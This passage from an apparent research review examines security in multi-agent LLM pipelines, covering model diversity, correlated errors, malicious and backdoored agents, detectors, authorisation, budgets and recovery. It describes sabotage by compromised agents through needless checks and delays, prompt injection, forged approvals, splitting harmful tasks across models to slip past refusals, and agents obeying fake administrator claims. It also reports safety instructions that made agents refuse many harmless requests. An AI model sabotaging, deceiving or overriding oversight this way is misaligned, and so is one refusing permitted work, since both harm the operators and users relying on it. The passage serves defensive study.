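| Suppliers | One company provides all the agents | Several companies each provide and run an agent |
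| Tools and protocols | All the agents use one database and one message format | Agents use different databases, and some communicate through MCP and others through A2A |
| Roles and privileges | Any agent can do any job | Only the data agent can open the figures, and only the writing agent can edit the report |

One kind of diversity doesn't guarantee another. For example, five companies might sell agents built on the same free model. An operator who bought agents from all five would have to trust five companies and would still be exposed to a backdoor in that model.

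Dividing privileges limits what an attacker can do directly. Suppose each of five agents has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised. If all five can send email, the chance that an attacker controls at least one agent that can do so is 4.9 per cent. If only one can, the chance is 1 per cent. But a compromised agent can still ask the privileged one to act for it, as in Lisichkin's attack on the Google agents. The division therefore helps only if the privileged agent checks requests from other agents.

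### How diversity can help an attacker

Every supplier gives an attacker another way into the system. But *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* points out that a dishonest supplier running several of the agents can use all of them to sabotage the task.

Different protocols also need software to translate between them. If each pair of protocols has its own translator, two protocols need one translator and five need ten. Even a translator without bugs can do harm. Yang and colleagues point out that a chain of exchanges may be unsafe even when each exchange is valid, because a translation or summary has dropped the origin, purpose or authority of a request.

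If the research agent marks a request as text from a web page but the next protocol has no field for a request's origin, the translator drops the mark. The data agent then receives what looks like a request from another agent in the system.

Safeguards also vary between agents, and an attacker can look for the weakest. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) reports that whether an attack succeeded depended on both the agent software and the model behind it. The models GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max resisted every attempt in one test condition. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, Claude Code was the most vulnerable of three agent programs because researchers had connected it to A2A, a protocol it was not designed to support and had no defences for. It resisted much better after they added a label to mark A2A messages.

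A user can exploit unequal safeguards by splitting a harmful job between models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) cites work by Jones and colleagues in which a strict model and a weaker one together completed harmful tasks 43 per cent of the time, while either model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. The user can give the strict model the difficult parts that look innocent and the weaker one the parts that the strict model would refuse. That experiment tested misuse by an outsider, but a malicious orchestrator could divide work the same way.

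Diversity may also make odd behaviour harder to recognise. If five copies of one model usually write short answers, a very long one stands out. Among five different models, a long answer may just be one model's usual style. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* describes a defence that picks the answer that most resembles a large enough group of the others, but warns that the defence's guarantee may fail when honest answers vary a lot in quality.

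The evidence for this concern is weak, however. That defence kept every attack's success rate at about 2 per cent or less in the main tests. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) presents a detector that reads the internal activity of the agents' models. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious agents it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 out of 1 across different models. A detector that handles several models one at a time could still struggle with a team that mixes them, but these results give no sign that diversity hides attackers.

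### What agents on one model share

Tomašev and colleagues list "cognitive monoculture" among the threats to networks of agents. They mean heavy dependence on a few underlying models or safety training methods, which can become a single point of failure. Shared training methods matter because even models from different companies may have learned to refuse the same things and let the same things through.

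A shared model also suits attacks that need several poisoned agents in one team, such as the backdoor designed by Xiao and colleagues.

Shared blind spots also make agreement less informative. Suppose a model accepts a certain kind of false claim 20 per cent of the time. If five agents judge such a claim independently, the chance that all five accept it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03 per cent.

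If the five are copies that always make the same mistakes, the chance is 20 per cent, and the four extra answers add nothing. For real copies, the chance is somewhere in between, because they have different instructions and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. An orchestrator that counts five matching answers as five separate pieces of evidence will still be too confident.

### One model or five suppliers

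In this comparison, every model has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. One team runs five agents on a single model, and the other uses five models from independent suppliers.

| | One shared model | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent compromised | 1% | 4.9% |
| A majority compromised | 1% | 0.001% |
| All five compromised | 1% | 0.00000001% |
| Average number compromised | 0.05 | 0.05 |

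The team with a shared model and the team with independent models have the same number of compromised agents on average. Compromises are rare in the shared-model team but affect every agent, whereas the more frequent compromises in the other team nearly always involve a single agent.

The better choice depends on what one compromised agent can do. If the agents vote on an answer, independent models reduce the risk about a thousandfold. If each agent does a separate essential part of the report, or if any of them can hold up the work, independent models make harm almost five times as likely. For a task between these extremes, independent models are safer if compromising all five agents would be more than about five times as bad as compromising one.

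The comparison also assumes the suppliers are equally trustworthy. Suppose an operator has one model with a 1 per cent chance of compromise and adds four from careless suppliers, each with a 20 per cent chance. The chance that attackers control a majority is then about 2.9 per cent, so the operator would be safer running all five agents on the first model.

### When different models share an origin

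Independence is the hardest assumption to defend, because models from different companies may have been trained on the same web pages or built from the same earlier model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor, and several developers could collect those same documents for training.

A small change to the calculation shows how much a common source of risk matters. Let s be the share of each model's 1 per cent risk that comes from the common source. Assume that a compromise of the source affects all five models and that the rest of the risk remains independent.

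| Share of risk from a common source (s) | At least one compromised | A majority compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

When only a tenth of the risk is shared (s = 0.1), the chance of losing the majority is about a hundred times higher than under full independence, but still ten times lower than with a single model. Unless s is very small, the chance is roughly s × 1 per cent, so adding suppliers barely reduces it. To lower it further, the operator would have to find suppliers with less in common.

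Agents that run on different models can still share a source of error, such as a compromised database. If five of them read it, all five may report the same false figure, and the orchestrator will see unanimous agreement. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of Sybil attacks, in which one attacker creates many agents that seem unrelated, so agents that appear to come from separate suppliers may not.

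### How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers cannot directly observe how likely two models are to share an undiscovered backdoor, but they can measure how often the models make the same ordinary mistakes. This at least indicates whether one model is likely to catch the other's errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these measurements in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given about 13 and 33 per cent.

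Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone who doesn't know the right one. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. An operator who picks the best model from each of five companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

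A connection between two models can be hard to see from outside. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 each got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Newer studies also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, since an operator can't be sure which model is best until someone has marked the answers. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the vote often failed to select it.

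*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

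n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, that comes to about 1.2.

Models can give the same wrong answer to most of the questions they both miss without often failing together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions out of 100. They both miss 8 of the same questions and give the same wrong answer to 6 of those. Their agreement is 75 per cent (6 out of 8) by Kim and colleagues' measure, but 19 per cent (6 out of 32) by the newer one. In this example, the second model repeats only 6 of the first model's 20 mistakes.

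All four studies measured errors with no attacker present. Two models can share many mistakes without sharing a backdoor, because an attacker may have compromised only one of them. Still, the results suggest that a checking agent will miss some of the false claims missed by the agent it checks, even when the two run on different models.

### Mixed teams under attack

Very few experiments compare mixed teams with single-model teams when an attacker is present. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. Three agents answered a question separately, read one another's answers, and revised their own over five rounds. The malicious agent had instructions to commit to a plausible wrong answer and argue for it briefly. The experiment therefore tests sabotage through bad answers, not through requests for extra work.

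In one set of tests, the researchers began with three honest agents on the same model and replaced one with an honest or malicious agent on a different model. The table gives the results on 262 hard maths problems, with Llama-3.1-70B as the original model and gpt-oss-120b as the different one.

| Third agent | Honest agents' changes of answer that were harmful | Honest agents' accuracy at the end |
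|---|---|---|
| Same model, honest | 89% | 42% |
| Different model, honest | 35% | 71% |
| Different model, malicious | 90% | 22% |

The pattern was the same but weaker for GPT-4.1 and for a team of very small models on easier problems. For GPT-4.1, the share of harmful changes was 74, 59 and 76 per cent.

Nilayam and colleagues use the share of harmful changes to calculate how suspicious an operator would have to be before rejecting the different model. The break-even chance that the newcomer is malicious is

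gain from an honest newcomer / (gain from an honest newcomer + loss from a malicious one).

Judged by final accuracy, adding a different model gains 29 points if it is honest and loses 20 if it is malicious, so the operator breaks even when the chance that it is malicious is about 59 per cent. An operator with any reason to trust the supplier would still add the model. A gain of 53.9 points and a loss of 0.9 would put the break-even chance at about 98 per cent, but that is far too high because the measure behind those figures ignores how many answers changed. After the first exchange, honest agents changed 12 per cent of their answers in the single-model team and 44 per cent when the newcomer was malicious, so harmful changes rose from about 11 to 40 per 100 answers.

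In the other tests, all three agents ran on the same model and one was malicious. The researchers then replaced one of the two honest agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b agent. They counted how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on problems that every honest agent had answered correctly at the start.

| | No attacker | Attacker, honest agents on one model | Attacker, honest agents on two models |
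|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The mixed team lost fewer correct answers every time. But gpt-oss-120b is a newer model trained to reason through problems, so it may have helped because it was better at maths rather than because it was different. The last column also counts it as one of the two honest agents, and including it could lower the figure even if it did not protect the other one. A comparison with an equally capable agent from the original model's family would help to separate the effects of ability and diversity.

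*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* also reports that attacks succeeded less often as the number of models available to the team increased from two to eight. In its experiments, malicious agents returned answers that the attacker had refined to mislead the manager. The attacker could not see the honest agents' answers, and a wider range of models may have made those answers harder to predict. The researchers did not test a team with only one model, so the results don't show the benefit of moving from one model to two.

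A single-model team can also resist malicious agents when its members can check the work. Lee and colleagues put four honest agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, in a group with three malicious ones and gave them competition maths problems. The group got 93.3 per cent of the problems right when each agent scored the answers it received, but only 10 per cent with the earlier method, which relies on each agent's stated confidence.

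In all three experiments, several agents worked on the same question, the setup in which diversity should help most. None of the experiments measured delay or tested what happens when agents from different suppliers do separate parts of a task and send one another requests. An operator who builds the report team that way takes on the risk of every extra supplier without having a second agent produce the figures independently for comparison.

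## Detecting malicious agents and limiting their requests

An operator can protect a shared task by finding the malicious agent or by limiting what any agent's requests can do. Finding the malicious agent is hard because a sabotage request looks like ordinary work. Limits apply to every agent, so they can help even when nobody knows which one is malicious, but they also hinder honest agents.

### Detection by personality

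Xie and colleagues built a detector called AgentXposed to catch the malicious agents they had designed. It uses information visible to the user, such as each agent's role description and messages. It also uses HEXACO, a model from human psychology that scores personality on six traits, including honesty-humility and conscientiousness.

The detector starts with a baseline. A language model reads an agent's role and early messages and scores the agent from 1 to 10 on each trait. As the work continues, the model updates the scores, and the deviation on each trait is

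|current score − baseline score|.

If the average deviation across the traits is more than 1 point, the detector moves on to questioning. For example, if an agent's six scores moved by 2, 1, 0, 3, 1 and 2 points, the average deviation would be 1.5.

At the questioning stage, the detector interviews all the agents on the task and adapts each question to the answers so far. This approach comes from the Reid technique, a criminal interrogation method that looks for contradictions and hidden intent. The language model updates the scores after each answer, and the detector identifies the malicious agent by how much it deviates.

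The table shows how well this worked on conversations about MMLU questions. The first figure in each pair is precision, the percentage of accusations that were correct, and the second is recall, the percentage of malicious agents that the detector caught.

| Attack | Centralised | Peer-to-peer | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior solution | 81 / 75 | 82 / 74 | 84 / 78 |
| Different question | 77 / 69 | 78 / 66 | 79 / 70 |
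| False claim | 77 / 66 | 78 / 68 | 79 / 68 |
| Delay | 75 / 60 | 76 / 56 | 78 / 64 |

Agents that only delayed the task were the hardest to catch in every topology. The paper reports an F1 score above 71 for every attack on peer-to-peer teams, but its own results give 64.75 for delay. The peer-to-peer percentages for delay are consistent with a test of 80 malicious agents in which the detector caught 45, missed 35 and wrongly accused 14 honest agents. The detector did much better against cruder attacks, scoring above 89 in centralised teams against agents that stated invented facts and agents with openly manipulative personalities.

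Each test team contained a malicious agent, and precision would be much lower where such agents are rare. Suppose that 10 agents in 1,000 are malicious, and that the detector flags 56 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag about 6 malicious agents and 50 honest ones, so only about one in ten flagged agents would be malicious.

Xie and colleagues chose HEXACO because research on people has linked its honesty-humility trait to deceptive and exploitative behaviour. HEXACO beat two other personality models, the Big Five and MBTI, on every attack in every topology. But this comparison shows only which personality model worked best, because it leaves out the simplest alternative of having the same language model read the messages and name a suspect without scoring any traits.

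The traits may not help much. An agent's manner comes largely from its instructions, which a developer can quickly rewrite. If a planted agent is malicious from its first message, its baseline already includes the bad behaviour, so there is no deviation to detect. An agent that delays a task by demanding endless checks would score high on conscientiousness, as a careful checker would, which may be why delay was so hard to detect. Xie and colleagues accept that fixed baselines would work less well if agents changed roles during a task.

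Questioning also takes time, so an attacker who only wants to delay the report would benefit from a defence that stops the work to question every agent.

### Following influence through the messages

Other detectors analyse how agents affect one another. One of them, G-Safeguard, turns a conversation into a graph of agents and their messages. It then applies a graph neural network, which describes each point in a graph using its own features and those of its neighbours. In the report task, the data agent's description would include information about the orchestrator after one step. After two steps, it would also include information about the writing agent, which is connected to the data agent through the orchestrator.

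The network can therefore flag an abnormal pattern of influence even when each message looks harmless. For example, the data agent might repeatedly stop work soon after the writing agent sends a message, even though the figures never change as a result.

This pattern may not show where the attack began. If the writing agent is following an instruction that the research agent copied from a web page, the detector would probably flag the writing agent and miss the page.

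To find the source, Yang and colleagues recommend a more detailed record, a graph that links items such as messages, memory entries, tool results and decisions to the items they depended on. Since dependence doesn't prove cause, they also want researchers to replay the task with a suspected step removed. If removing the web page also stops the demand for second checks, the page probably caused it. Yang and colleagues reviewed 20 evaluations that recorded full traces of what the agents did, and only one reported an explicit graph of this kind.

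Detection methods depend on what the observer can see. An observer that covers the whole system may have only coarse logs, while one that watches a single agent and its neighbours sees more detail but misses most of a request's path. In a hop-by-hop system, there may be no observer that can collect the full record. An observer that can collect it is an attractive target, because it holds sensitive information and may have the power to remove agents.

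### Acting without knowing intent

An honest, faulty or malicious agent could make the same request for a second source. A detector can't observe the agent's motive, and if asked about it, the agent may only send another plausible message.

An operator doesn't always need to know whether an agent is malicious before limiting its requests. Suppose an honest agent's requests for a second source reveal an error a quarter of the time, and the writing agent has made 12 requests that revealed none. An honest agent would get that result about 3 per cent of the time (0.75¹²). The orchestrator can reasonably stop granting the writing agent's requests for checks, whether the agent is malicious, faulty or just unlucky.

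This rule will sometimes be unfair, because one or two agents in an honest team of 50 would have such a run by chance. An attacker could also protect its record by planting small errors and then asking for the checks that find them. But refusing one type of request does less harm than removing an agent by mistake.

Xie and colleagues compared removing a suspected agent with reminding it of its role over several messages, which the system sent while posing as the client. They tested both methods on the agent that pressed for an inferior solution. Removal raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several of the tests on knowledge and arithmetic. On programming problems, removal lowered accuracy in all three topologies, possibly because the team lost a useful member. Reminders raised accuracy on those problems by 2 to 4 points. A reminder would presumably do little against an agent whose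 model contains a backdoor.

An attacker might also use a removal process against honest agents. On Microsoft's internal platform, researchers got agents to support a false accusation against another agent, and the same tactic could get an honest checker removed.

### Who is asking, and what they may ask for

Other defences limit requests without trying to detect malicious agents. They can all apply to the writing agent's request for a second source, which would delay the report by five minutes.

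Authentication proves who sent a message, usually with a digital signature. The orchestrator can use it to confirm that a request came from the writing agent and not from an outsider using its name. But a compromised writing agent can sign its requests too. In Lisichkin's attack on Google's agents, the harmful comment did come from the trusted account it appeared to come from. The orchestrator also has to include the proof of who sent a request when it passes that request on in its own words.

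Permissions limit what the request can lead to. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, propose a registry for systems in which agents create other agents. The registry records what each new agent may do when its parent creates it, and software outside the model checks every tool call against that record. A parent can't grant a permission it lacks, and the child gets only what its role requires:

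child's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions ∩ permissions its role needs.

Nobody can change the record later, so an attacker can't talk the parent into adding permissions.

In the report task, the orchestrator might be able to read every source, edit the figures and create new agents. It could create an agent for the second-source check and give it permission only to read one named database. Even if the agent followed a hidden instruction in that database, it could not edit the figures or create new agents, though it could still read the database slowly or report a false discrepancy.

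Some current systems restrict agents much less. Cai and colleagues found that OpenClaw by default gives a new agent every tool except four that manage sessions, so an agent created for a narrow job can also run commands on the computer. They also showed that one agent could shut down another created by the same parent, which an attacker could use to stop a checking agent mid-task. Under their registry, an agent could shut down only the agents it had created.

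An operator can also tie a permission to the user's original task. Agentic JWT, a design by Yang and colleagues, does this by linking each authorisation to the user's intent and the planned work. For the report, the task record might list the company, the year and the permitted sources. This check would block a request to email the figures to a stranger but allow the request for a second source, because checking figures is a normal part of writing a report.

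### A test of authorisation in a four-agent pipeline

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, measured what happens when an agent that approves actions is compromised. In their pipeline, a supervisor, which was ordinary software, passed each task along in a fixed order. A researcher gathered information, a validator approved or rejected the proposed action, and an executor carried out approved actions on an isolated database of 1,000 email records.

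With authorisation on, the executor required a signed token valid for one task and one use. It also checked each action against a written policy, whatever the validator had decided.

The researchers used two attacks. In the memory-poisoning attack, they replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals and held the signing key. In the hijacking attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document that contained a fake approval, and a working validator then read the researcher agent's summary. The researchers ran 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones, each three times per condition.

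| Attack | Defence | Validator's review bypassed | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | Authorisation | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hijacking | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Hijacking | Authorisation | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Hijacking | Authorisation and observer | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

Authorisation stopped every unsafe action under memory poisoning, even though the validator was compromised in every run. The 100 per cent bypass rate was by design, because the forging program never called a model. The hijacking attack got no unsafe tasks past the validator until the researchers added the observer.

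In the memory-poisoning test, the policy alone blocked every unsafe action. When the researchers required only the token, every unsafe action went ahead because the attacker had the key and could sign anything. The token might stop an attacker without the key, but the experiment didn't test this.

The result also depends on a correct policy. The main policy copied the labels the researchers used to score the test, so the lack of unsafe actions shows that the executor enforced the rules it was given. A second policy, written by hand without the labels, also stopped every unsafe action. But the same team wrote the tasks and the policy, and an operator facing unfamiliar tasks would find it harder to write rules that fit them all.

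The hijacking results are more relevant to sabotage. The fake approval seems to have made the validator suspicious, and the validator blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. That would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to obstruct the work. Authorisation couldn't help, because it can only block actions the validator has approved, not restore those it has rejected. The fall from 59.3 to 49.1 per cent is within the normal variation between runs.

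The experimenters then put an observer between the researcher agent and the validator. The observer was another call to the same model, with instructions to remove any claim that the task had already been reviewed or approved. It could not approve or block anything itself. With those claims removed, the validator blocked only 7.4 per cent of safe tasks. It also approved about 3 of the 72 unsafe ones, but authorisation stopped those.

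Safin and colleagues warn that their fake approval was conspicuous, and the observer removed it 97.2 per cent of the time. A more plausible message might get past the observer and persuade the validator. They also used only one model and one pipeline.

The request for a second source would pass every check in this pipeline because it contains no fake approval, comes from the right agent and is for a permitted action. The executor would authorise it every time, even if the writing agent asked ten more times. Safin and colleagues cite a related problem that Ando calls the "alignment paradox", in which an auditor approves an unsafe action because it matches the user's request.

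### Limits on time, tokens and delegation

An operator who wants to stop permitted but wasteful requests needs to limit their total cost. One way is to make each agent pay for the work it hands out from its own budget:

tokens the agent uses + budgets it gives to others ≤ its own budget.

If the orchestrator gives the second-source check 20,000 tokens, the data agent can use them all itself, or keep 5,000 and divide 15,000 among three helpers. The helpers can divide their shares again, but the check will never use more than 20,000 tokens in total.

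A limit on delegation depth, meaning how many times agents can pass work on, is weaker by itself. If each agent can send 20 requests and the chain can go two levels beyond the first request, the total can still reach 1 + 20 + 400 = 421 requests. The limit is useful, though, because short chains are easier to trace and have fewer handovers where the origin of a request can get lost.

Time needs its own limit because an agent can delay a task while using very few tokens. If the 22-minute report is due in 25 minutes, the orchestrator can't wait five minutes for the second source. But it could let the writing agent start while the data agent makes the check. The report would still be ready in 22 minutes unless the data agent finds an error, in which case the writing agent has to correct what it has written so far.

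The operator also has to decide whether agents share a limit or have separate ones. A shared limit of 10 minutes for extra checks caps the total delay, but a malicious agent could use it all and leave nothing for an honest agent that finds a real problem. Giving each of the four workers its own 5-minute limit would prevent this, though attackers who controlled all four could then cause a 20-minute delay.

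When a request reaches its limit, the orchestrator should end that request rather than the whole task. Otherwise an attacker could stop the report by using up the limit on one request. The orchestrator could continue with the figures it has and tell the user that nobody has confirmed them against a second source.

There is little direct evidence of how well these limits work against sabotage. On Microsoft's platform, action limits eventually stopped the relay message, but only after it had run up costs for the agents' users. Xie and colleagues found some indirect support for limiting discussion. In a team of three peers, one of which kept shifting the question, accuracy on programming problems fell as the number of rounds rose from one to four. The experiment varied the number of rounds only for teams under attack, so the longer discussion itself may have caused some of the drop.

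### Isolated tools

Isolation limits the damage when a tool is compromised or an agent misuses it. In the report task, the tool that looks up the second source could run in its own environment, where it can connect only to that one database and can't change files elsewhere. It could use a password that expires when the check ends.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks on various AI agents by the company's security testers. When an agent's environment blocked all but essential network connections, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They could still often extract passwords through the chat if the agent could read them. The company therefore recommends keeping passwords in a separate store and revoking temporary ones as soon as a task is finished.

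The testers had less confidence in instructions that warn an agent against risky behaviour, or in a second model that judges its actions. They often claimed to be administrators or to be debugging the system, and the agents regularly complied. A model acting as judge also tends to approve common steps such as installing a software package, even though an attacker can use a package to run any code. NVIDIA recommends fixed controls outside the model as the first line of defence. It has some commercial interest in this advice because it offers its own isolation product, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that product.

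An isolated tool can still give a wrong answer or take too long. The malicious library that made Codex add a five-minute pause, for instance, worked without internet access. Isolated tools therefore also need time limits and checks on their output.

### Independent checks of the work

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of correcting the errors they had introduced. The Challenger adds to each agent's instructions so that the agent can dispute other agents' work. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. The table shows programming scores for Self-collaboration, a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

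| | No errors introduced | AutoTransform (faulty instructions) | AutoInject (altered messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

AutoTransform lowered the team's performance by 32.9 points, and the two defences together recovered 31.7 of them, or 96.4 per cent. This figure is the share of lost performance recovered, although the paper's summary describes it as the share of errors recovered. It is also the best result, as recovery for AutoInject was 93 per cent.

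These are large gains, but the test was favourable because programs are relatively easy to check and nobody attacked the Inspector. An attacker who controlled the Inspector could read and rewrite every message in the team.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a system should assign work based on how easily someone can verify the result. Software can check a mathematical proof, so it hardly matters who wrote it. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or supervision that takes a lot of resources. In the report task, an agent can look up a sales figure in seconds, but an explanation of why sales fell is harder to confirm.

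The Challenger and the Inspector would not necessarily stop the request for a second source, since it contains no error. The Challenger might even make a malicious agent harder to notice, because frequent objections would become normal. The orchestrator could instead ask the writing agent which figure looks wrong, and look up that one figure before ordering a full check. An honest agent that has found a discrepancy can easily answer, and if a malicious agent invents an answer, a quick search would probably expose it.

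### The cost to cooperation

Agents that are more suspicious may also refuse legitimate work. Peigné and colleagues measured this in the simulated chemistry laboratory where malicious instructions led to explosions. They tried adding safety instructions to every agent's prompt and, separately, giving agents a "vaccine", a false memory of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely. Each defence had a passive version, in which agents only refused malicious instructions, and an active version, in which they also tried to stop the instructions from spreading.

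In a separate test, the researchers gave agents requests that were unusual but harmless and counted how often they complied. The table gives averages for five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
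| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions prevented some explosions but made the agents much less cooperative. With passive instructions, teams refused on average about 35 more of every 100 harmless but unusual requests than without them. The effect was even stronger for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose acceptance rate fell from 91.7 to 16.7 per cent with active instructions. On GPT-3.5, instructions also appeared to make the laboratory less safe, although the difference could be due to chance.

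The vaccines left cooperation almost unchanged, so security measures don't always make agents less cooperative. The active vaccine was also the best at preventing explosions. But these attacks were blatant, and many were presented as emergencies. A false memory of refusing a dangerous order may not help an agent recognise a needless check.

Willingness to carry out odd requests is also only a rough measure of teamwork. A team could refuse many of them and still finish its main task on time, or accept them all and work badly together. Peigné and colleagues suggest measuring how well the whole system performs instead.

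An operator can reduce the burden of these controls by being strict only where mistakes would do serious harm. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database. The second-source check only reads data, so a time limit may be enough. A request to publish the report should meet a higher standard.

### Recovery after an attack

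Even after a malicious agent is removed, its influence may remain in files, memory, passwords and the agents it has created. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have evaluated recovery less directly than prevention or containment. They describe recovery as finding everything the attack has affected, revoking any authority passed on to other agents, repairing the stored information and confirming that the system is safe again.

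The operator revokes a compromised agent's permissions first, because the agent could otherwise undo the repairs. If a compromised writing agent has created two helpers, the operator has to revoke their permissions too. Temporary passwords make this easier because any that the operator overlooks will still expire.

Undoing changes depends on what the system has saved. Suppose the orchestrator discovers at minute 16 that the data agent's figures are false, while the writing agent is still at work. If its records show that the research didn't depend on those figures, it only has to replace the figures and restart the writing. The report is then ready after

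16 + 6 + 8 + 4 = 34 minutes.

If the orchestrator can't identify which work the false figures affected, it has to start again, and the report takes 16 + 22 = 38 minutes. Even in the better case, the report is 12 minutes late. An operator can restore an old version of a file, but can't recover the lost time or recall an email that an agent has already sent.

Memory is harder to clean when agents have copied it. Cai and colleagues point out that a new agent may receive a copy of its parent's memory and then work separately. If someone deletes a malicious instruction from the parent at minute 12, an agent created with a copy of it at minute 10 can still follow it.

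One proposed defense is a log that all the agents share and only the parent can add to. The parent records each withdrawal of information in the log, and each child has to check the log before using an item it has received. The item is valid only if the log contains no withdrawal of it after the child received it. The writing agent could keep its old copy of the research notes, but the withdrawn instruction would no longer have any effect.

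A compromised child agent can ignore the log, so software outside the model would have to enforce the check. The check may also miss information that an agent has reworded. For example, if the writing agent has already turned a false note into a paragraph of the report, withdrawing the note leaves the paragraph in place unless the system has recorded the paragraph's source.

Limiting what agents copy reduces the cleaning needed later. Cai and colleagues suggest dividing memory into labelled parts and giving each new agent only the parts its role requires. The data agent would then never receive a malicious instruction stored with the research notes. This depends on accurate labels, and the researchers leave the labelling for future work.

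Memory kept between tasks needs the same treatment. In Ahn and Chang's experiments, a false remark in a record of past success misled honest agents after the attacker was gone. An operator who removes a malicious agent therefore has to review the records of successful tasks it took part in, as well as the failures. Deleting all these records would be safest, but the team would lose whatever it had learned from them.
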